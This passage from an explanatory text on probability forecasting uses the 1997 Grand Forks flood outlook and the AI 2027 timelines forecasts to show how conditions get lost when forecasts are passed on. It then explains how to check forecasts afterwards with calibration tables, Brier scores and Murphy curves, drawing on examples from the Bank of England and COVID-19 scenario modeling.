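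Recommendations are most useful when the probability is low but still above the threshold for acting. Students given percentages often ignored a 17 to 23% chance that justified salting, and people facing a rare disaster may be just as likely to take the risk. A forecaster could write, "There is only a 5% chance of a flood, but we recommend moving your car, because moving it takes little effort and a flood would destroy it." Giving the reason lets readers who have no car, or whose car is hard to move, see that the advice doesn't apply to them.

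Sometimes the authorities have to decide for everyone. If a wildfire could close the only road out of a town, people who wait for a higher probability before leaving may block the road or endanger rescuers, so an evacuation order is justified even though residents' own thresholds differ. Publishing the probability with the order still helps, because residents who know there was a 20% chance of the fire reaching them are less likely to think the forecasters were wrong when it doesn't.

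When readers have different stakes, the forecaster can explain how to find the threshold instead of choosing one for them: "There is a 20% chance of frost tonight. Cover your plants if losing them would cost more than five times as much as covering them." This addresses the mistake of the students whose average threshold was 31% instead of 17%. It may not work for everyone, since explaining the arithmetic didn't improve decisions in LeClerc's second experiment. But those students never saw the probability, so they couldn't apply the arithmetic. Forecasters should test the sentence by asking the people who will receive it what they would do at 10%, 20% and 40%.

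## Making sure the conditions reach those who act

Officials, engineers and reporters can change a forecaster's message as they pass it on, even if the forecaster has tested it on its readers. They tend to repeat the number but often leave out the conditions. This happened in 1997 to a flood forecast for Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, across the Red River.

### The 49-foot outlook

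In February 1997, the Red River basin held an exceptional amount of snow. Forecasters ran their river model 60 days ahead from the existing snowpack, assuming a normal spring thaw. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, part of an official survey made after the flood, describes the two cases they ran. The river at East Grand Forks would crest at 47.5 feet with no further precipitation and at 49.0 feet with normal precipitation. The forecasters ran no case with above-normal precipitation.

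The outlook of 27 February gave both numbers with their conditions, but no probabilities. Forecasters could have estimated one from past outlooks. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, the river reached or passed the higher number in 6 of 12 years between 1980 and 1997, so the survey team put the chance of this at about 50%. Those 12 years include 1997 itself, so a forecaster in February 1997 would have counted 5 years in 11, or 45%, which is still a clear warning that the river could easily go above 49 feet.

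Many readers understood something quite different. They took 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest levels the river would reach.

### The blizzard and the missing words

On 5 and 6 April, a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation. Until then, the daily bulletins had given an outlook crest of 49.0 feet "with normal pcpn" (precipitation). From 6 April, they gave only "Outlook crest 49.0 feet". The National Weather Service explains in its timeline of the flood that forecasters dropped the condition because above-normal precipitation had already fallen. But they kept the number they had calculated by assuming normal precipitation, and repeated it every day until 13 April.

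They had some reason to wait. The storm had cut off much of their data, and new airborne snow measurements arrived only on 13 April. On 3 April, the model had pointed to a crest well below 49 feet, and the forecasters had been reluctant to lower the outlook, so 49 feet may still have looked like a reasonable guess after the blizzard. But the basis for that figure had changed, and readers couldn't tell. Many expected the forecast to rise straight after the storm, and the survey team found that repeating the old figure made people more confident in it.

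### From flow to height

The Weather Service's model calculates flow, the volume of water passing each second. Forecasters convert flow into river height with a rating curve, which the US Geological Survey draws from past measurements. In 1997 the flow exceeded any measured at East Grand Forks, so the forecasting software extended the curve with a formula. The resulting heights were too low, and forecasters raised the predicted crest as they realized this.

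| Time in April | River level | Forecast crest |
|---|---|---|
| 14th, 16:30 | 43.7 feet | 50.0 feet |
| 16th, 16:20 | 48.4 feet | 50.0–50.5 feet |
| 17th, 12:15 | 49.6 feet | 50.0–50.5 feet |
| 17th, 21:25 | 50.9 feet | 51.5–52.0 feet |
| 18th, 9:05 | 52.0 feet | 53.0 feet |
| 18th, 19:50 | 52.6 feet | 54.0 feet |

On the evening of the 17th, the river was already higher than the crest that had been forecast at noon. It crested at 54.35 feet, 5.35 feet above the outlook. At the other forecast points on the river, crests were within one or two feet of the outlook.

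The forecasters' calculations still differed from the actual crest by about 3.8 feet. A later hydraulic analysis attributed 2.0 feet of this gap to the river's very gentle slope, which makes the height at a given flow vary during a flood. It attributed another 0.8 feet to bridges and 0.4 feet to an underestimate of the peak flow. The remaining 0.6 feet was unexplained.

Subtracting 3.8 from 5.35 leaves roughly 1.5 feet for the blizzard and anything else that changed after February. The split is rough, because the extra water also pushed the river further along the untested part of the curve. But it suggests that assuming normal precipitation, the condition stated in the outlook, added less to the error than assuming the extended curve would hold at record flows. Nobody reading "49.0 feet with normal precipitation" could have seen that second assumption. A third case with heavy precipitation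 would have helped, but its number would still have been too low.

### What people did with the number

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which was helping to build emergency levees, used the February outlook to obtain $8 million for early work. For this purpose, the outlook's number was more useful than the vaguer warning of "severe" flooding that the Weather Service had issued two weeks earlier.

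The forecast of 49 feet reassured many residents and officials. The city had survived the record flood of 1979, which reached 48.8 feet, so another 0.2 feet seemed manageable. In March the director of the Weather Service had predicted the "highest floods in 150 years", but people in the Grand Forks area told the survey team that they had felt ready for the flood in the forecast.

When crest forecasts replaced the outlook in April, some people treated each forecast as a maximum and others treated it as certain. Those who allowed for error estimated it at 2 to 10% of the forecast height, or one to five feet for a 50-foot forecast. These answers come from interviews after a disaster and were reported without counts, so they show that interpretations varied but not which was most common.

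As the forecasts rose, crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees, until it was too late to move resources to critical facilities or higher neighbourhoods. On 16 April, with the forecast at about 50 feet, the Corps told its field staff to raise the levees to 54 feet. That was a generous margin, but the levees failed two days later, when the river was between 51.6 and 53.0 feet. The flood directly caused no deaths, but the National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* puts the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion.

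Local officials and the Corps shared responsibility with the forecasters, because they chose how high to build and could have asked how often past outlooks had been too low. But they couldn't have known that the curve had been extended beyond its measurements unless the forecasters told them. The forecasters themselves may not have noticed at once, since the survey team recommended that the software clearly warn them when this happens. The Corps did have its own extended curve, from a Grand Forks project it never built.

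### What a probability could have changed

Suppose the Weather Service had published a 16% chance that the river would pass the levees, and that another $50 million would have paid for higher levees and moving property out of the way. Both numbers are invented. Even if this work had prevented only a tenth of the $3.6 billion of damage, the decision threshold would have been about 14%, which is below the 16% chance, so the work would have been worthwhile. Nobody could have worked this out from a forecast of "49 feet".

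It is less certain that the city would have acted. People who found 49 feet reassuring might also have been reassured by 16%, just as students in the road-salting game were by a 20% chance of freezing. Higher levees might also have failed, because water was seeping badly through the ground behind the existing ones on 18 April. But people could have moved hospital equipment or family belongings regardless of the levees, and a probability would have given them a reason to start weeks earlier.

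The users surveyed disagreed about what they wanted instead. Some wanted a single best estimate, some a range, and some a full set of probabilities. Others wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. The survey team was cautious about immediate changes, but the recommendations in National Weather Service (1998) include using past outlooks to estimate the chance of exceeding each outlook level, and extending a probabilistic system from a trial in Des Moines to the whole country. The Weather Service later extended the system, and its spring outlooks for the Red River now give the chance of exceeding a series of levels.

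### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The title included a year but no probability.

Kokotajlo and colleagues qualified the year in their first footnote, where they wrote that the scenario showed "something like our mode" and that their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The two can differ by years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and smaller chances in each later year. Their mode is 2027, even though they think there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive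 that year, and their median is 2030.

Scott Alexander, one of the authors, was franker in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*. He answered "Sort of no" to whether the team really expected things to move this fast. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and the rest of the team had later medians. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile" fast one, which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

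Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have since published their median forecasts regularly. The table gives their median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April dates apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

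| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear whether their forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, but some of them had been assuming the opposite. For more than a year, even a careful reader couldn't have passed on the condition correctly. The three decided that all their forecasts would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

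The forecasts moved again in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

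### Where conditions get lost

Headlines have little room for conditions, and forecasters write some of them. The full title of the November post ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It leaves out "likely" and the assumption of no slowdown. Suppose "likely" meant 60%, and there was a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027. The unconditional chance would be 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, which is too low to call likely.

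Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That wording is more cautious than "will happen", but it could describe a 1% chance or a 60% one, so a reader who remembers only the headline can't tell how seriously to take the date.

Summaries lose conditions when they compare numbers that measure different things. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he and his co-authors now thought AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, objected that such reports compared the year it had originally considered most likely with new medians or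 model outputs. This comparison made the delay look like several years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two to three years, and Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the most likely year had moved only to about 2028 or 2029.

The AI Futures Project also complained that some articles implied it had been confident about 2027. It wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and the project says that publication denied making any mistake. Some of the reporters' confusion was understandable because the project hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. Lifland also thinks the name *AI 2027* helped focus people on the date more than the team had expected. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the team moved the warning about modes and medians from the footnote into the introduction.

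A number in a table or chart can get separated from its label. The project's website opened with a forecast based on Lifland's estimates and said so beside the graphs, but journalists attributed it to Kokotajlo, who is better known and expected AI to arrive sooner. For automated coding, Kokotajlo's median in January was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, so the "early 2030s" reported in the press was closer to Lifland's. The project has since made Kokotajlo's forecast the default, which fixes this error, but a reader who copies the graph can still leave out the name. The Grand Forks outlook had the same weakness, since two crests side by side look like a range unless each is labeled with its condition.

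In a chain of briefings, each person has to remember the forecast's condition and repeat it. Suppose a hydrologist briefs an engineer, the engineer briefs the mayor, and the mayor briefs the press. If each listener passes on the condition four times in five, and nobody restores it once it is lost, it reaches the public only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

Old numbers also last because replacing them is troublesome. The Grand Forks forecasters were reluctant to lower their 49-foot forecast before the blizzard and kept it afterwards. *AI 2027* kept its story's original dates because moving them by a year was too much work. In both cases, the forecasters had a better estimate than the one most people remembered.

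### Handing over a forecast

Directive 203 addresses part of this problem for US intelligence analysts. It requires them to distinguish the assumptions they make to frame or support an argument from the judgements they reach. They must state any assumption the argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgement. At Grand Forks, the forecast crest of 49 feet was a judgement, while normal precipitation and the extended curve were assumptions. The outlook stated only the precipitation assumption and gave no estimate of how high the river might rise if it was wrong.

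The directive governs what analysts write. A forecaster can follow a short procedure to make sure the conditions also reach the people who act.

Forecasters should put the condition in the same sentence as the number, preferably before it. "If precipitation is normal from now on, the river will crest near 49 feet" is harder to cut carelessly than "49 feet, assuming normal precipitation", because anyone who keeps only the first half has no number to repeat. The November AI forecast could have been titled "Unless developers slow down, AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027". If there is room for one number but no condition, forecasters should give the unconditional probability.

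The next step is to name a sign that the condition has failed, one that recipients can observe. Checking for "above-normal precipitation" requires a table of averages, but anyone with a rain gauge can check for an inch of rain or melted snow in one storm. Some signs are visible only to specialists. With the software warning that the survey team recommended, forecasters would know when they had passed the end of the rating curve and could then tell everyone else.

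The forecast also needs an expiry date, and it should expire early if the sign appears. This can leave a gap before the next forecast, as it would have at Grand Forks, where the new one took eight days. Forecasters can fill the gap by preparing another number in advance in case the condition fails. If the Grand Forks forecasters had run a wet case in February, they could have switched to it on 6 April. Without one, they could still have written, "The 49-foot outlook assumed normal precipitation and no longer applies. Prepare for a higher crest. We expect to issue a new forecast by 14 April."

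Forecasters should then list the names and telephone numbers of the people who must hear about a change, and say who will call them. About 50 people attended a flood meeting in the region on 27 February, so the Weather Service already knew many of those it needed to reach. The list should include people who might know something the forecaster doesn't, such as the engineers at the Corps who had the other curve. Forecasters who expect press coverage can add reporters to the list and send them one sentence they are happy to see quoted alone.

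Finally, forecasters can ask each recipient to repeat the forecast back, as pilots do with clearances so that air traffic controllers can catch mistakes. People tend to answer yes to "Do you understand?", so it is better to ask "What is the highest the river could go?" or "What will you do if it snows heavily in April?" In February 1997, anyone who answered "49 feet" to the question about the river would have revealed the misunderstanding that the survey team discovered only after the flood. Asking each person is practical with a few dozen officials but not with a whole city, for which forecasters have to test the wording beforehand instead.

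### The Grand Forks outlook, rewritten

The February outlook might have read as follows. The dates, the 49 feet and its roughly even chance come from the Weather Service's records. The other numbers are illustrative.

> "As of 27 February 1997, there is about a 50% chance that the Red River at East Grand Forks will pass 49 feet this spring, and a 16% chance that it will pass 51 feet. There is a 20% chance that a storm will bring an inch or more of rain or melted snow before the crest. If it does, the chance of passing 51 feet is 60%. Otherwise, it is 5%. Nobody has measured the river here at flows this high, and these figures allow for that. This outlook expires on 13 March, or as soon as such a storm arrives. If one does, the 60% chance applies until we issue a new forecast. We will telephone both cities' engineers, the Corps of Engineers and the hospitals the same day."

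Engineers would replace 51 feet with the highest level they trusted their levees to hold. The Weather Service renewed its actual outlook on 13 and 27 March without changing the numbers. If it had renewed this version instead, a city engineer would have known on 6 April that the outlook had expired and that the river now had about a 60% chance of passing 51 feet. The first new forecast came eight days later, and the levees failed four days after that.

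## Checking a probability forecast after the event

The rewritten Grand Forks outlook gives a 16% chance that the river will pass 51 feet, and in 1997 the river rose more than three feet above that level. Events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six, so we can't tell from this flood alone whether the forecaster underestimated the risk.

### What a single outcome can tell you

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky.

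Suppose a second general had put the chance of winning at 40%. Defeat was twice as likely under that forecast (60%) as under the first general's (30%). Someone who had trusted the two generals equally should now think it two-thirds likely that the second had the better number, which is a modest change. The same defeat would be much stronger evidence against a general who had claimed a 99% chance of victory, because that forecast left only a 1% chance of losing.

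Evidence accumulates slowly when the forecast events are rare. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) argues that there have been too few presidential elections to support claims of forecasting skill. Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite a 70% chance in each of ten elections, which takes about 40 years. If 70% is right, there is a 92% chance that between five and nine favourites will win. But if favourites win only half the time, there is still a 62% chance of a result in that range. Results from individual states add less evidence than they seem to, because polling errors often affect many states at once.

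After a single event, a reader can still check whether the forecaster defined the event and whether the probability took account of what was known when it was issued. Even if the river at Grand Forks had stopped at 49 feet, the forecasters could have been faulted for not telling people that they had extended the rating curve beyond its measurements.

### A calibration table and a score

With repeated forecasts, it is possible to count. This invented record covers 50 days of rain forecasts.

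| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Wet days | Share wet | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1.80 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.40 |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.70 |
| All | 50 | 20 | 40% | 8.40 |

The first four columns are a calibration table. Only eight of the ten "90%" days were wet, which is weak evidence that the forecaster is slightly overconfident about rain, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see two or more dry days in ten about a quarter of the time. Finding 20 or more dry days in 100 would be much stronger evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see that in only about one in 500 such records.

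The last column is used to calculate the Brier score. For a 70% forecast, the squared gap is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on each wet day and 0.7² = 0.49 on each dry day. The squared gaps for the six wet days and four dry days add up to 2.50. The total for all 50 days is 8.40, so the Brier score is 8.40/50, or 0.168.

That score means little without a comparison. Forecasting the base rate of 40% every day would have scored 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.240. The forecaster's score is 30% lower. This comparison is slightly hard on the forecaster, because nobody knew beforehand that exactly 40% of these days would be wet. In practice, the base rate should come from earlier records.

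Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, split an average score into three parts, which here are

0.240 − 0.076 + 0.004 = 0.168.

The 0.240 is the score from forecasting the base rate, 40%, every day. The 0.076 is the credit for separating wetter days from drier ones, calculated as the average squared distance between each row's share of wet days and 40%. The 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration, calculated as the average squared distance between each forecast and the share of wet days in its row. Forecasting 40% every day would earn no credit and incur no penalty. Relabelling 70% as 60% and 90% as 80% would remove the calibration penalty, but would improve the score by only 0.004.

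Squaring the gaps also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70% and 0.30 by forecasting 100%. If the score were the plain gap instead of its square, the same person could expect 0.42 from the honest forecast and 0.30 from the exaggerated one, so they would do best to exaggerate.

### How the score measures people's costs

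The Brier score can be derived from the decisions that people make with a forecast. The derivation sets the loss L to 1, so that each person's decision threshold t is also their cost of protection. It assumes that thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that everyone protects themselves when the forecast p is above t. A person's avoidable expense is the amount they pay or lose beyond what they would have with a perfect forecast.

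If it rains, people with thresholds below p have already paid for protection, as they would have with a perfect forecast. People with thresholds above p lose 1 when they could have paid t, so their avoidable expense is 1 − t. The average over everyone is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2.

If it stays dry, people with thresholds below p have wasted t, and the others have lost nothing. The average is

∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2.

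Both results are half the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The Brier score is therefore twice the avoidable expense, averaged over users with every possible cost-loss ratio. In the 50-day record, users waste an average of 8.4 cents a day for each dollar at stake, compared with 12 cents if they rely on the base rate. A perfect forecast would save all 12 cents. This forecaster saves 3.6 cents, or 30% of that, which matches the percentage improvement in the Brier score.

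Palmer and Richardson credit Murphy with showing this link in 1966. They also average over different amounts of rain to get a broader score, which the European weather centre uses for its ensemble. By that score, the ensemble's value roughly doubled in the 15 years to 2014. If perfect forecasts would save Europe's economy €100 billion, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase the saving from €10 billion to €20 billion.

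These figures assume that users' thresholds are evenly spread, but many real cost-loss ratios seem to be below 0.15. Other scores weight thresholds differently. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) both set out its weights. It weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. That makes it more suitable for people who guard against rare disasters, but a forecaster who gives zero chance to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, however good the rest of the record is.

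### Murphy curves

An average score can hide a group of users who do badly. *Probability Contracts* (2026) gives an example in which an AI language model produced two probabilities for the same event. Averaging the two gives a better expected Brier score than picking one at random, but it led to higher losses in 3 of the 20 combinations of model and cost tested.

A Murphy curve shows the result separately for each threshold. The table gives four points on the curve for the 50-day record, in cents of avoidable expense per day for each dollar at stake.

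| Decision threshold | Using the forecasts | Using the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| 85% | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The curve plots twice this expense so that the area under it equals the Brier score. People with a 5% threshold protect themselves every day, whichever source they use. People with an 85% threshold would do better to ignore the forecaster. They pay for protection on the "90%" days, but only 80% of those days are wet, which is below the 85% needed to justify the cost.

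If one forecaster's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, every user, whatever their costs, should prefer that forecaster. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a case when they compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The American agency NOAA had a Brier score of 0.144, against 0.184 for the Korean Space Weather Agency, and its curve was lower throughout. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, but an infinite logarithmic score. When two curves cross, the better forecaster for a given user depends on which curve is lower near that user's threshold.

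### Overconfidence among national security officials

The rain record shows slight overconfidence, but Friedman found far more among national security officials. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO members and partner countries who were attending four institutions, including the US National War College. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 judgments in total.

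When officials gave statements a 90% chance of being true, 57% were true, and when they gave statements a 10% chance, 32% were true. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit.

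The effect on decisions depends on the threshold. Suppose an official's 90% and 10% forecasts come true as often as the survey answers did, and people use the forecasts to decide whether to protect against a $100 loss.

| Cost of protection | Forecast | How often the event happens | Decision | Extra cost over 100 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | 90% | 57% | Protect | $1,800 |
| $50 | 90% | 57% | Protect | None |
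| $50 | 10% | 32% | Don't protect | None |
| $20 | 10% | 32% | Don't protect | $1,200 |

In the first row, protection costs $7,500 and prevents only $5,700 of losses. In the last row, people save $2,000 on protection but lose $3,200. Overconfidence doesn't harm people with a threshold of 50%. This is another reason to distrust a simple count of right and wrong calls, which effectively judges every forecast at that threshold.

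Friedman also tested a remedy. Before the survey, some randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a worthwhile improvement for two minutes of reading, although 0.274 is still worse than the score from answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

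The survey measured quick intuitions, mostly about present facts. The officials were even more overconfident about future events, but those questions may have been harder. Carefully prepared forecasts can be underconfident, as a study Friedman cites found for 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence division. He advises officials to treat a feeling of 90% certainty as closer to 60%, which is sensible for someone with no forecasting record. This correction would have made the Canadian forecasts worse, so a forecaster's own calibration table is a better guide when there is one.

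### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

The hydrologist in the river town gave a 60% chance of a flood if April was wet and 5% if it wasn't, along with a 20% chance of a wet April and a 16% chance of a flood overall. Suppose April is dry and there is no flood. The 60% forecast can't be scored, because it applied only to a wet April, but the other three can. With one wet April in five, the 60% forecast could be tested only about four times in 20 years, while the 16% forecast could be tested every year. Publishing the unconditional probability therefore makes a forecaster easier to check.

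When a forecaster has published only a conditional forecast and the condition was not met, it may be possible to rerun the model with the conditions that occurred. If the new result is close to the outcome, the unmet condition explains the error. If it is still far off, the model or the forecaster's judgement also contributed to the error.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) used this approach to examine its worst recent miss. In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall back. Inflation instead reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The forecast had assumed that gas prices would follow the futures market, but by the third quarter of 2022 the assumed price was 77% below the actual one.

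| Source of the error | Approximate size (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Energy prices differed from the assumed path | 4 |
| Other world export prices rose more than staff had forecast | 1 |
| Those prices affected UK inflation more than the models assumed | 2 |
| Everything else | 1 |

Only the first row shows a failed condition, because the Bank had forecast world export prices itself and the third row shows an error in how its models worked. Even the first row is somewhat uncertain, because staff calculated it with a newer model that treats energy differently. Rerunning the 2021 model would test the 2021 forecast more directly.

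As well as energy prices, a fair rerun has to correct any wrong assumptions that made the forecast's error smaller. The August 2021 forecast assumed that Bank Rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points, but the Bank had raised it by 5.15 points by September 2023, which helped to hold inflation down.

Checking whether a forecast's conditions held can also count against the forecaster. Since mid-2021, inflation has averaged nearly two percentage points higher than the Bank of England had forecast two years earlier, and the Bank found that failed conditions explain little of the gap. For forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, energy prices later fell more than the Bank had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. Bank staff think second-round effects on wages and prices were probably an important cause of the error.

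The Bank's record looks better when compared with those of others who faced the same shocks. Over the past decade, its inflation forecasts were about as accurate as the average of outside forecasters. This suggests the shocks were hard for anyone to foresee, though all the forecasters could have made the same mistakes.

### Judging projections only while their assumptions held

Rerunning old models takes work, and a project with many teams may not be able to do it. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined projections from several research groups, published 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. Most rounds had four scenarios, which paired two levels of one assumption, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as a more or less infectious variant.

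Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, judged the assumptions and the models separately. They first discarded every week after an unanticipated variant became dominant in the United States. Then they kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

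New variants invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. While the assumptions held, the Hub's combined 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases, hospitalizations or deaths about 79% of the time. The outcome therefore fell outside the range about four times as often as it should have, although Howerton and colleagues describe the coverage as near the target. The typical individual model's ranges contained the outcome only around 40% of the time, so combining the models was clearly worthwhile.

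Separating the two kinds of error shows where the Hub needed to improve. In the summer of 2021, its projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave even though its assumptions about how easily the variant spread were about right, so those assumptions can't explain the miss.

This method has a weakness, because the evaluators choose which scenarios to keep after seeing the outcome. If the models were sound and the evaluators chose correctly, the chosen scenarios should usually score best. They did in only 57% of comparisons, which suggests that some of the other projections were right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues think that rerunning the models with updated assumptions might be a better test.

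### Keeping conditions from excusing every failure

Forecasters could avoid ever being wrong if they could set aside any forecast whose condition failed. Taylor defends the Bank's errors after the energy shock by comparing them to homework graded with the wrong week's answer key. This defence is fair if the Bank stated the condition in advance and nobody could have predicted that it would fail, but it would be a poor excuse if someone thought of the condition afterwards.

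A forecast should have few conditions, because it can be scored only if all of them hold. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, 81% of forecasts with two conditions can be scored, but only about 35% of those with ten.

Forecasters should record their forecasts in writing before the outcome is known, in a place where they can't change them. Aitken and colleagues put their 2025 monsoon forecasts in a public archive as they produced them, so anyone can confirm what they predicted.

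Finally, someone other than the forecaster has to be able to check whether the conditions were met. Howerton and colleagues could compare only 19 of the 28 main assumptions in the Hub's published rounds with data. Forecasts about AI have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows development "substantially". Readers could easily disagree about whether a six-month delay counts unless the forecast states in advance how long a delay must be.

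These rules don't stop a forecaster from repeatedly choosing bad conditions. Taylor criticizes the Bank for assuming that interest rates will follow the market path, which has been a poor predictor for about 20 years. He thinks this assumption helped make the Bank's forecasts err in the same direction from February 2025 to February 2026. A forecaster who gives a probability for each condition can be scored on that too, and should report how many forecasts were set aside. If a forecaster gives a condition a 90% chance and it fails half the time, that is a forecasting error, even if every conditional forecast was sound.

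### Checking whether forecasts helped anyone

A single trial generally can't measure a forecast's expected benefit to farmers, even with perfect data on what each farmer gained. Aitken and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 3 for trials that give the forecast to some farmers and not to others, then compare their profits.

In their example, the forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood. If each farmer who receives it spends $100 to prevent a loss of $500, the expected benefit is 0.8 × $500 − $100, or $300 per farmer. The trial will show a benefit of $400 per farmer if the flood comes and a loss of $100 if it doesn't. Adding more farmers makes either result more precise but no closer to $300, because they all had the same weather. To estimate the expected benefit, researchers would need to pool trials from many seasons and regions.

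Profits can mislead even then, because risk-averse farmers may reasonably accept a lower average income (Proposition 4).

Aitken and colleagues propose measuring changed decisions instead. A farmer who trusts a forecast changes plans only if a different choice now looks better. If the forecast is calibrated and includes what the farmer already knew, that choice really is better in expectation. They conclude in Proposition 5 that the number of farmers who benefit from a forecasting service is at least the average number who change a decision because of any one forecast. The number who benefit can be larger because a farmer whose plans stay the same this year might change them after next year's forecast.

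A forecast's effect is also easier to detect in farmers' decisions than in their harvests. The forecast affects a harvest only by changing what farmers do, and pests, prices and luck affect it too. By Proposition 6, for any test based on payoffs, there is a test based on decisions that is at least as good at detecting a real effect and avoiding a false one. This assumes that researchers can observe every relevant decision. A survey that asked only about planting dates would miss a farmer's decision to buy different seed or take a job in town.

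Researchers need to check a forecast's calibration before they count the decisions it changed. An overconfident forecast could persuade thousands of farmers to plant too early, and researchers who only counted changed decisions would record all of those farmers as having benefited.
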